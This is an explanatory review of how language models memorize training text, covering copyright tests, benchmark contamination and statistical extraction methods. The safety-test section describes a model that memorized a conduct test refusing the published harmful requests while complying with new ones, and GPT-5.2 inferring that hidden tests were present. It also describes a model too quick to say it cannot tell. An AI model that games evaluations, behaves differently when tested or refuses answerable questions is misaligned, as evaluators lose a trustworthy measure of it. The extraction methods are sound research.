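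Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, supports neither party but largely favours treating training as fair use. Sag, who teaches law at Emory University, argues that technical copying is fair if it does not communicate the author's expression to a new audience and does no other significant harm to the market. He says a court should judge whether a model's purpose is transformative by looking at its outputs "under realistic conditions". By this standard, a passage that only a determined researcher can extract would presumably count for little. Sag also considers internet-scale licensing impossible.

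The standard has considerable merit because most of the harm to authors comes from what readers can obtain. It would not protect every developer. ChatGPT returned the German lyrics in response to simple queries, so OpenAI would probably have had trouble with those outputs under Sag's approach too.

It is less clear whose behaviour counts as realistic. People share prompts that work, so others may be able to quickly use a method that took a researcher weeks to find. The legal scholar Jane Ginsburg and colleagues, whose work Authors Alliance discusses, argue that a developer that fails to secure its system against such prompts could weaken its fair use claim. They compare this with the Google Books case, where the court considered how well Google protected its scans.

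Authors Alliance, a group that favours wide access to authors' work, thinks these fears are overstated. It argues that a passage on its own doesn't compete with the book it came from, and it would rather let models memorize widely and protect private, non-commercial use. This argument is convincing for an isolated paragraph of a novel but weaker for song lyrics or a news article, where a few hundred words may be the whole work.

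In another case, music publishers claim that Anthropic wanted its models to memorize lyrics. Their motion includes an internal report's statement that models like Claude "memorize A LOT, like a LOT". Stein had not ruled on the fair use motions when Authors Alliance reported on the New York litigation in November 2026.

### A test based on ease of extraction

Lemley and Cooper think American courts will probably take a position between the two extremes and hold that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. Lemley formerly represented the defendants in *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

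The argument starts with the American copyright statute, which defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed", meaning stable enough for someone to perceive, reproduce or communicate it for more than a moment. Microsoft Word can produce any novel, but it doesn't contain them, because the user has to type every word. In a filing system, the name of a file is enough to retrieve the whole text. So it matters how much the user has to supply. A model that continues a novel for hundreds of pages from its opening sentence behaves much more like the filing system. If thousands of attempts produce nothing of a book, then as far as current methods can show, the model does not contain a copy of it in any meaningful legal sense.

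The difficult cases lie in between, such as when a passage of the novel comes out once in 1,000 tries. If the passage was already in the model, Lemley and Cooper reason, then so were the 999 other outputs, and the model would contain more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. It seems more natural to say that the model generated all 1,000 outputs when prompted. On this view, the one matching output may infringe, but the model is not a copy.

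They see the weakness in this reasoning. The memorized passage may have a probability of one in 1,000, while each alternative has a probability of one in 100 million. The passage is then 100,000 times more likely than any alternative, and only training on the novel can explain the difference. The result can also change with the decoding procedure. Beam search keeps several promising continuations and looks for the most probable one overall, so it may return the same passage on every run. Whether the passage is easy to extract would then depend on the software used with the weights, even though the weights are identical.

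### Why Lemley and Cooper dislike their own answer

Lemley and Cooper call the result unsatisfying. A developer would have to ask the question separately for each model and each work. If researchers found a better method of extraction, a lawful model could become an infringing copy without any change to its weights. Developers also can't easily check every work in advance. Lemley, Cooper and colleagues used more than a year of processor time to test about 0.1% of one collection of some 200,000 books.

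Lemley and Cooper also object that the rule would burden developers who publish their models' weights the most. A company that keeps its weights private makes a limited number of copies, while every download of an open model makes a new one. The open developer could therefore face much larger damages for the same memorized novel, and they see no good reason for this difference.

The remedies could also be out of proportion to the harm. Copying even part of a book can infringe, and courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, which could include the model itself. Removing only the book from the weights would be milder, but complete removal is considered very difficult and perhaps impossible, and attempts can damage the model in other ways.

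If a court found that the model is a copy, the developer would not automatically be liable. The developer could still claim fair use or argue that the copying is too trivial to matter. Courts have accepted the second argument for films that show a copyrighted work only briefly in the background. If a product's safeguards make the novel very hard to extract, a court might treat the copy inside the model the same way, although no court has yet done so.

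Lemley and Cooper would prefer a rule that depends only on whether the model generates infringing output. They suggest that Congress could drop the word "reproduced" from the definition of fixation, so that a copy would have to reach someone. But they don't recommend asking Congress to reopen the statute, because they fear lobbying would make it worse.

### What European rules require of outputs

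European courts may settle the legal status of outputs before that of models. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over answers that its Gemini chatbot gave about the publisher's articles, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In the non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the court not to answer the questions about training, since nothing showed that Google had trained on those articles. He still discussed those questions, partly in provisional terms, and took the view that training involves acts of reproduction. If the court follows his advice, it will leave the Munich question open.

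He was more definite about outputs. Gemini had looked up articles on the web, and an answer based on such an article can infringe the publisher's rights if it lets the reader skip the original. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that anyone may still use the facts in the article. So a model that looks up a text instead of memorizing it can quote long passages accurately, but it can still infringe by repeating too much of what it finds.

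The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, also focuses on outputs. The code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its copyright chapter commits them to "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards that prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms of service or, for open-source models, warn users against them in the documentation. These duties apply whether a company uses the model in its own product or supplies it to others. Companies can choose which safeguards to use, and the code does not require them to remove memorized text from the weights.

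### What each legal test would reward

The tests give developers different reasons to change how they train. The table applies them to a model trained on a copyrighted novel. It leaves aside fair use and other defences, and its entries are predictions because no court has ruled on most of these situations.

| The developer's choice | Any memorized work is a copy | Only an easily extracted work is a copy | Only outputs count |
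|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the memorized novel in private weights and filters the answers | Infringes | Uncertain, because the filter blocks users but the weights still hold the text | Complies if the filter works |
| Publishes the same weights | Infringes, and each download is a new copy | Infringes if the novel is easy to extract, and each download is a new copy | Depends on who is responsible for what users generate |
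| Trains the model so that a passage comes out only about once in 1,000 tries | Probably infringes | Probably complies | Complies in most uses, but a matching output may still infringe |
| Trains the model so that no known method extracts the novel | Complies as far as anyone can show | Complies until a better method appears | Complies unless the model gives the text in another way, such as by retrieval |

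The Munich approach gives developers a strong reason to act before or during training. They could license the novel, leave it out, delete extra copies of it, or use a training method that makes exact wording harder to store. A filter added afterwards would reduce the damage but would not undo the infringement. The approach also gives developers some reason to suppress memorization of exact wording in general, because they cannot test every work separately.

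Under a test based only on outputs, a developer would have to reliably stop the model from producing near-copies and overly detailed summaries as well as exact passages, even when users look for ways around the safeguards. This is easier for a company that runs its own chatbot than for one that publishes weights, since users can run an open model without filters. Even under this test, the developer of an open model may therefore do better to keep the novel out of the weights.

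Some quotation of copyrighted text is lawful, which is a reason to control a model's outputs rather than suppress memorization during training. A developer that suppresses exact wording during training can exempt texts in the public domain. But a critic may also lawfully quote two sentences of a copyrighted novel in a review, and a model trained this way would have to look them up. A model that had memorized the novel could supply the two sentences and decline to continue, but only if it could reliably distinguish the critic's request from an attempt to get a whole chapter.

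## The view that test questions and answers should stay out of training

People test a language model on a few hundred questions to predict how it will do on questions outside the test. If the model has memorized the test, its score no longer supports that prediction. This can easily happen with public benchmarks, because their questions, and often their answers, appear on web pages that models train on. Many researchers therefore want developers to keep test material out of the training data.

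### How memorized answers distort a score

Suppose a model can solve a share *a* of all problems of some kind and has memorized the answers to a share *c* of the test, with hard and easy problems equally likely to be among them. It gets every memorized problem right and a share *a* of the others:

score = c + (1 − c) × a

A model that can solve half the problems of a given type and has memorized the answers to a fifth of a test will score 60% on it but still solve only 50% of new problems. It will also rank above a better model that can solve 55% and has memorized nothing.

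The extra score is c × (1 − a), so it shrinks as models improve. A model that can solve 90% of the problems gains only 2 points from memorizing a fifth of the test. A strong model's score can therefore be nearly right even if the model has memorized much of the test. Models often memorize only part of an answer. A model may recall only which file contained a bug, for example, but that can still save it much of the work.

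### Remembering a fact and remembering a question

A test of factual knowledge such as AA-Omniscience measures recall, so a model that learned the date of the Peace of Westphalia from history books deserves credit for knowing it. But the test's questions are only a sample of a much larger body of facts. A model trained on the questions and their answers would know those answers and perhaps few others. If it had learned only that the answer to question 17 is B, it would get the question wrong if someone reordered the options.

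Recalling a fact from training can count as ability in a general knowledge quiz but as contamination in BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says the model scored 86.9% with search tools. With the tools and the separate reasoning step turned off, it still scored 24.0%, partly because some answers had leaked online. The model had worked out the answer in some of the longer responses, so Anthropic considers the 15.1% accuracy of the short responses a better upper limit on memorization.

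The line is harder to draw for programming. An engineer who knows Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, will fix bugs in it faster than one who doesn't. A model's general knowledge of Django is therefore part of its ability, but its memory of how Django's developers fixed a particular bug is not.

### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 Python projects, including Django. The model gets the report or request and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. Because the projects are open source, the original fixes are public.

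Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave models only each problem's report and the project's name and asked which file needed changing. The projects contain more than 700 Python files on average, and a programmer would normally have to look through the code to find the right one. The models named a correct file for up to 76% of the problems. They did so for at most 53% of 245 similar problems from seven other popular projects, such as NumPy and pandas.

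The 53% shows that a model can often name the file from the wording of the report or from general knowledge of a well-known project. Only the 23-point gap suggests that the models had specific knowledge of SWE-bench, and some of that gap could arise if the files in SWE-bench's projects have more predictable names.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the code instead. They renamed files, functions and classes, so that "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". They also changed the order of definitions, rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did, and paraphrased the reports. Together, the changes lowered the share of problems solved by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points in four models. The largest drop was in a model tested only on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of leakage. In the other three, renaming alone lowered the share by 6.0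 to 7.4 points, while paraphrasing the report lowered it by at most 2. On one Django problem, the disguise increased the number of steps from 37 to 217, although the final fix was the same.

Odd names would slow down a human programmer too, so the disguise may simply have made the problems harder. To check this, Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 problems newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 17.27% with or without it. This evidence is helpful but thin, because 17.27% is only 19 problems. On the older problems, the model had solved about a quarter fewer with the disguise, and a drop of that size here would be only four or five problems. The renaming also can't separate memory of a test problem from familiarity with Django, since it would hurt a model that knew Django well but had never seen the benchmark's problems.

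### OpenAI's decision to stop reporting scores

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because of faulty tests and contamination (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that was not in the problem description. Such faults increase the advantage from contamination, because a model that has seen the original fix may know the name that other models would have to guess.

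GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called "edit_only" that was not explicitly specified in the problem. The model's written reasoning included the option and a correct guess that Django had added it around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, and a separate model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem and its fix from the problem's ID number. GPT-5.2 received the hint that a function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None", and produced a fix that checked for a missing username or a missing password, although the hint did not mention the password.

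These examples show that the models had memorized some of the material, but OpenAI did not say how many problems each model could recall. Chen and colleagues estimated this for their own models. They revealed each report piece by piece while human experts looked for details that the models could not have got from the prompt. The experts found clear signs of recall for more than 65% of the problems, and recall of the fix or its tests for more than 18%.

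### Anthropic's screening of flagged problems

Anthropic continued to report the benchmark. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. To find out whether memorization explained the difference, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every solution with the original fix and estimate the probability that the solution came from memory. Anthropic instructed the model to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. It also used a simpler program to check for copied comments. If any attempt by any of the models looked suspicious, Anthropic removed that problem for all of them and recalculated the scores.

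At the main setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each of three versions of SWE-bench and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points, so the memorization Anthropic detected explains at most about a quarter of it. Mythos Preview also improved on internal tests that were not in any training data. This is good evidence that it is much better at programming than Opus 4.6.

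It's less clear that 93.9% accurately measures Mythos Preview's ability. OpenAI's audit implies that about 82 of the 500 problems are so faulty that they are extremely difficult or impossible to solve. A model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, so Mythos Preview must have solved about 50 of them. Perhaps it is good at guessing what the original developers would have done, or OpenAI judged some problems too harshly. Memorization is also a plausible explanation. Anthropic found that adding the flagged problems back lowered the scores of its older models but not that of Mythos Preview. It says this is consistent with the new model having memorized some of the harder problems.

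### Contaminated mathematics tests

Contamination can also mislead researchers about which training methods work. Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, rewards a model for good answers. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. In 2025, researchers reported that Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, even when the rewards were random. Llama models gained little or nothing from the same training.

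Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the Qwen models had been trained on the test problems. In a variant of the standard extraction test, they gave the model the first 60% of each problem's text and let it continue. For comparison, they used a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, after the Qwen2.5 models.

| Model | Test | Completed the problem exactly | Gave the right answer |
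|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems at random and repeated the reinforcement learning on them. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones caused performance to collapse.

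Random rewards might help a model recall memorized answers because the training algorithm is designed to keep each token's probability within 20% of its previous value. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the corrections at the two limits roughly cancel out. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the algorithm sometimes pushes the token's probability up but never down. Tokens that already have a high probability, such as those in a memorized solution, become even more likely.

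The evidence that Qwen had memorized much of MATH-500 is very strong, but it is less certain that this explains the gains from random rewards. Part of the improvement came from the model adapting to the chat format, since the original model did much better without it. Random rewards could also have failed on long arithmetic for other reasons, because it is a different task from the problems in MATH-500. The result doesn't count against reinforcement learning in general, because correct rewards improved performance on problems that the model could not have memorized.

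### Studies that found little memorization

Several studies from 2026 suggest that memorization now has a modest effect on coding scores. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) had engineers write 284 new tasks based on 18 public projects. They compared the models' work with reference solutions for the 160 tasks that involved writing tests or reorganizing code, and found "no clear evidence of solution leakage". The models had had little opportunity to memorize solutions to these new tasks, so the result supports writing new tests more than it supports relying on old ones.

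Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, had Claude Opus 4.6 solve nine SWE-bench Verified problems five times each in separate sessions, on the theory that recalled solutions will be identical while reasoned ones will vary. OpenAI had reported that other models recalled three of the problems. For two of these, Opus 4.6 gave the same fix all five times, in under six seconds on average. For the third, from which Opus 4.5 had quoted a code comment, Opus 4.6 reasoned at length and produced different solutions. Song calls the third a false alarm, but a model can remember a passage and still solve the problem without using it. Nine problems are also too few to estimate how common such cases are.

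The largest of these studies is *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether a model had trained on a project by having the model complete rare words from the project's code. It also checked whether the fix for each problem was still in the public code just before the model's training data ended. Removing the problems that met both conditions lowered the scores of the ten best SWE-bench Verified entries by 5% to 12% of their original value. On Multi-SWE-bench, whose entries used older models, scores fell by as much as 56%.

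The smaller figures may still overstate the effect, because the remaining problems are harder. For most of the top ten entries, 174 problems remained, and 15% of those would take a person more than an hour, compared with 9% of the full set. The top entry's score fell from 78.8% to 74.7%, but it falls by only about 1 point if each difficulty level keeps its original weight. With the same weighting, the tenth entry's score falls by about 5 points instead of 8.

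The loss was 42.5% for a model from 2023 and 5.2% for one from 2025, which Wu, He and colleagues interpret as a sign that newer models generalize better. They may well be right, but the smaller loss doesn't mean that newer models memorize less. If a model can solve most problems without having memorized them, removing the memorized ones will barely change its score.

Researchers can measure contamination directly only when they control the training data, as the Hubble developers did when they inserted test sets on purpose. Otherwise they rely on indirect methods, each of which can miss contamination or report it where there is none.

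| Method | Can miss memorization when | Can wrongly suggest it when |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a missing detail or the rest of a question | The model knows the answer but cannot recite the question | The detail is easy to guess |
| Compare the model's solution with the original | The model recalls the idea but writes different code | The problem has only one natural solution |
| Repeat the problem in separate sessions | The model varies the wording of a recalled solution | The report already contains the fix |
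| Check whether the training data contained the fix | The model learned it from a discussion or an older copy of the code | The model saw the fix but did not memorize it |
| Disguise or reword the problem | The model recognizes the problem anyway | The disguise makes the problem harder |

Suppressing verbatim recall could make some methods of detecting test questions in training data less reliable. A model trained not to reproduce exact wording might fail to complete a truncated mathematics problem but still remember its answer. The test would then appear to be absent from the training data, although the model's score would be as inflated as before.

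### Ways to keep tests out of training, and how they fail

Developers can search their training data for test questions and delete them. Anthropic does this and removes images that match those in its tests. It still found that most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a test about charts in scientific papers, were in its pretraining data. Exact searches also miss translations and paraphrases.

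A developer loses almost nothing by deleting copies of a test from the training data, but can lose a lot by deleting everything that reveals the answers. Wu, He and colleagues found that The Stack v2, a large public collection of code, contained more than 85% of the projects behind six bug-fixing benchmarks. Most of the fixes were still in the projects' later versions. A developer could avoid this contamination by leaving out projects such as Django, but the model would then be worse at helping people who use them. Textbooks pose the same problem because they contain many exam questions and also teach the subject.

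Test writers can put a unique string of characters, often called a canary string, in each of their files so that developers can find and discard them. OpenAI recommends that developers strictly respect these markers and that test writers protect published tests with passwords. But a marker doesn't work if a developer ignores it or if someone copies a question into a forum post without it. It also doesn't help when the answer comes from an ordinary source, such as the release notes for Django.

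Keeping the test private avoids most of these problems. OpenAI now favours tests such as GDPval, for which experts write the tasks privately, though it acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes, and public tests have turned out to contain many. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The problems came mainly from the tasks' instructions and tests, not from contamination.

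A new test can stay out of training data for a while even if it is public. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after the training data for Claude Mythos Preview ended, and the model scored 97.6%, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6. Two of the three AI judges were Anthropic models, but memorization of the problems cannot explain the result. The advantage is temporary. Given 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete a fifth of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, but none from the 2025 contest. The 2025 problems have now been online long enough to enter the training data of newer models. Contests also vary in difficulty from year to year, which makes progress harder to track.

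Researchers can instead alter an old test so that a memorized answer becomes wrong. Anthropic did this with 100 CharXiv items, for example by asking about the second-lowest line in a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two competing models all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals. Contamination therefore probably did little to raise the original scores, though the altered items may have been slightly easier. Lightly paraphrasing a question is a weaker check because the model may still recognize it, and the memorized answer is still right. Some tests are hard to alter without changing their difficulty. Anthropic had this problem with MMMU-Pro, a test that uses images from textbooks and exams, and chose not to report a score.

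### Safety tests

Companies also use tests to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and contamination can make the results misleading. A model that has memorized a test of dangerous abilities will look more dangerous than it is, while one that has memorized a test of good conduct will look safer than it is, because it may refuse the published harmful requests and comply with new ones.

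There is much less direct evidence that published tests of conduct have entered training data than there is for coding and mathematics tests, and scores on conduct tests are hard to interpret. BBQ, a test of social bias published in 2021, includes some questions that do not give enough information for an answer, and the right response is to say so. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview got 100% of these right but only 84.6% of the questions that did have an answer, down from 90.9% for Opus 4.6. A model that had memorized the test should have done well on both kinds. The scores fit better with a model that is too quick to say it cannot tell, a habit it could have learned from general training in caution or from exposure to similar questions.

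A model can also recognize that it is being tested without having seen the test before. When GPT-5.2 worked on the Django problem with the missing option, it wrote in its reasoning that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. It must have learned about the option in training, but it could have guessed from the instructions or the style of the task that there would be hidden tests. Removing test questions from the training data would not prevent such guesses. Researchers would instead have to make the test harder to distinguish from ordinary use.

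## How much training text models can reproduce

A model that reproduces a passage from its training data may have memorized it, or the passage may have been easy to predict. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues use a deliberately trivial test to show why counting matches is not enough to tell the difference. They put the start of a Wikipedia article in the prompt and told a chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data are public, to repeat the text word for word. The model succeeded for 70.1% of 3,000 articles from its training data and for 70.6% of 3,000 articles that people wrote after its training data ended, which it could not have memorized.

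Researchers can make the same mistake. Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a sentence counts as memorized if a prompt shorter than the sentence can make the model output it. By this test, Llama 2 13B has memorized the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take. Cooper and colleagues showed that, by a slightly relaxed version of the test, it has also memorized a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but passing this test doesn't prove that it did.

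To separate memorization from ordinary prediction, researchers can use matched controls, which are texts that the model cannot have seen in training but that otherwise resemble the texts being tested. The rate at which the model reproduces the controls shows how often ordinary prediction alone is enough. Carlini and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2022 by giving their prompts to GPT-2, but they changed the model instead of the text, so differences between the models could explain part of the gap in reproduction rates.

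### A test with a chosen error rate

Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a conformal test, a statistical procedure that limits how often researchers wrongly call a passage memorized.

1. Choose the passages to test and collect N controls with the same source, format and length.
2. Choose a false-positive rate α, which is the highest acceptable chance of calling an unseen passage memorized.
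3. Score each control by how readily the model generates it, for example by the probability that the model produces the passage's ending from its beginning.
4. Calculate K = α(N + 1), rounded down. The K-th highest control score is the threshold.
5. Score the test passages in exactly the same way, and call a passage memorized only if its score is above the threshold.

With 99 controls and a false-positive rate of 5%, K is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so a passage counts as memorized only if its score is higher than the fifth-highest control score. If the five highest control scores are 0.30, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, a passage that scores 0.03 counts as memorized, but one that scores exactly 0.02 does not.

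The test works because a passage the model has never seen is just one more text of the same kind as the 99 controls. Its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it will land in the top five only 5% of the time. Researchers can also express the result as a p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) / (N + 1)

A researcher claims memorization if p is no greater than α, here 0.05. The passage scores 0.03 and four of the 99 controls score higher, so its p-value is 5/100, which just meets the threshold. With 99 controls the p-value can't go below 1%, so a researcher who wants a false-positive rate of 0.1% needs at least 999.

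The false-positive rate applies to each passage separately. A researcher who tests 1,000 unseen passages at a 5% false-positive rate should expect about 50 false positives. The test also puts no limit on false negatives, the memorized passages that it misses.

Good controls can be hard to find. There will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a researcher would have to compare the old ones with other detective fiction and disclose that choice. Sometimes a control contains text from the training data, such as an old quotation. That can raise the threshold and make the test miss some memorized passages, but it does not produce extra false claims of memorization.

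### Short endings and long endings

Cooper and colleagues applied the comparison to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, which had not yet been trained as a chatbot. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data, dated 2021 to 2023, and used 5,000 passages from 2024 entries as controls. The model received the first 50 tokens of each passage and continued it by greedy decoding.

| | 10-token endings | 50-token endings |
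|---|---|---|
| Exact matches for text seen in training | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| Control level | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Control level as a share of the matches | About 24% | About 5% |

About 24% of the apparent extractions of 10-token endings are therefore false positives, although the comparison cannot show which ones. For 50-token endings, the control level comes from a single match, and that passage turned out to be in the training data, so even the 5% is an overestimate. These results support using 50-token endings in the standard extraction test and cast doubt on studies that counted much shorter matches without controls.

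Other researchers have concluded that extraction is poor evidence of memorization at any length, because models can complete word for word text that was not in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that those studies often overlooked near-duplicates of the supposedly unseen text, and that a test with matched controls already accounts for text that a model can guess. The near-zero control level for 50-token endings favours their argument.

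### How often a passage comes out

The standard test gives a yes or no for each passage. But when a product picks tokens at random, the same prompt may produce a memorized passage on some attempts and not on others. Probabilistic extraction measures how often this happens. Researchers multiply the probabilities that the model gives to each token of the true ending, given everything before it:

p = Pr(token 1 | prompt) × Pr(token 2 | prompt and token 1) × … × Pr(token 50 | prompt and tokens 1 to 49)

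Researchers can calculate the probability that a model will reproduce the ending of a passage without generating any text. They run the true passage through the model once and multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the ending. The product shrinks quickly with length. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 50-token ending has a probability of only about 0.5%.

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, give a formula from earlier work for the number of attempts *n* needed for a chance *q* of at least one success:

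n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01, a 90% chance of at least one success takes log(0.1)/log(0.99), or about 230 attempts. If the probability is 0.5, four attempts are enough.

Probabilities also let researchers set a stricter false-positive rate. At a rate of about 0.1%, the OLMo model had memorized an estimated 2.64% of the 50-token Wikipedia endings and 1.06% of the 10-token ones, with expected false positives subtracted. The short endings had produced ten times as many exact matches, but they provide less evidence of memorization. A short ending needed a probability above 95% to count as memorized, while a long one needed only about nine in a million.

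The yes-or-no test can miss passages that a model often reproduces. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a passage from *The Great Gatsby* whose exact ending had a probability of 14.3% in Llama 1 13B, so it would appear about once in seven attempts. Greedy decoding produced a slightly different ending, which had a probability of 14.8%, so the test recorded a failure. The probability of producing the ending exactly or within five token edits was at least 71.6%.

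The same researchers measured how much this matters for OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Under the standard test, 0.61% were extractable. The share rose to 1.42% when they counted every exact ending with a probability of at least 0.1%, and to 2.57% when they also allowed up to five token edits. The rates for unseen Wikipedia text stayed near zero. Larger models had more of these near-matches. For *The Great Gatsby*, allowing small differences added 76 passages for Llama 2 7B and 1,606 for Llama 2 70B. Many of the differences were trivial, such as the spacing around a dash.

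How much training text a model reproduces also depends on the type of model. Diffusion language models start with masked tokens and fill them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. Luo and colleagues found that these models leaked substantially less personal information than ordinary language models given the same kind of prompts. Exact recall generally increased when a diffusion model filled in the text over more steps.

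### Memorized but out of reach

To measure how much of a book a model has memorized, Cooper and colleagues compared it with a control, a newer book by the same author. They paired Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, with *The Secret of Secrets*, which came out after that training. They paired *The Hunger Games* with a later book in its series, after removing the later book's quotations from older works such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The highest probability the model gave any remaining 50-token ending in the control became the threshold for memorization in the older book.

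Across four pairs of books, these thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. They are this small because they cover 50 tokens, and a probability of 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens works out to a typical probability of about 38% per token. The model never exceeded that on any passage of the new Dan Brown novel. If it exceeds that on a passage of the old one, it has probably learned something from that passage, even if it is far from able to recite it.

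By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, a little over half of *The Hunger Games* and nearly a third of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It had memorized almost nothing of the fourth book, Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*. Most of these results do not depend on borderline cases, since 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still counts as memorized when the threshold is raised 100,000-fold. But each threshold comes from only one control book, and the overlapping passages are not independent, so this method, unlike the conformal test, can't guarantee a false-positive rate.

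Most of the memorized text would never appear in practice. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing once. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. For the book with the lowest threshold, a probability just above 10⁻²⁷ is enough to show memorization, though a passage that unlikely would take about a million times longer to appear.

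Within 100,000 attempts per passage, the model would reproduce only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7% with small differences allowed. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage "extractably memorized" only if it beats the controls and is also nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts. The distinction is useful because the 68.5% measures what the weights contain, which may matter to a court that treats stored text as a copy, while the 12.3% is closer to what someone could get out.

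Beam search can shift the boundary between the two. The version Cooper and colleagues used for near-matches can find some low-probability passages with about as much compute as 20 ordinary attempts, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can run it.

### Books in open models

Lemley and Cooper warn that no broad statement about how much AI models memorize can hold for all models and works. The best evidence comes from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), in which Cooper, Lemley and colleagues studied 200 books and 14 open models. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, prompted the model with the 50 tokens at each position and calculated the probability that it would produce the book's next 50 tokens. They counted those next 50 tokens as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%.

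Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized the most, reached this level for only about 0.6% of random passages from the whole collection of nearly 200,000 books. But the same model had memorized about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table shows how much of two novels fell within endings that a model would produce with at least the given probability.

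| Model | Harry Potter, at least 1% | Harry Potter, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

All three models were trained on both novels, so being in the training data is not enough for a book to be memorized. Popular books probably get memorized most because people quote and copy them all over the web, which would fit the earlier finding that recall rises with repetition. Even models that had memorized little of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* could reproduce its most famous lines.

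Size alone does not explain why some models memorize more than others. Llama 3.1 70B memorized about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with about 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Newer Llama models generally memorized more of particular books than older Llama models of similar size.

The amount also depends on how much of the book the researchers supply. For *Beloved*, the extractable share from Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. When the researchers tried novels from 2025, which the model could not have seen, only copyright notices and popular quotations reached the threshold, so the increase was not just because long prompts make any text easier to guess. In one of these novels, the model's chance of reproducing any other passage was at most about one in 10 quadrillion, even with long prompts.

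The researchers drew half of the 200 books at random and picked the other half, which included many popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta, so the sample does not fairly represent the whole collection. The percentages also don't show how much of a book someone could get without already having any of its text, because this method requires about half of the book for the prompts. For the first Harry Potter novel, however, the researchers needed only the opening words to generate their nearly complete copy, which scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is identical. They call this an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

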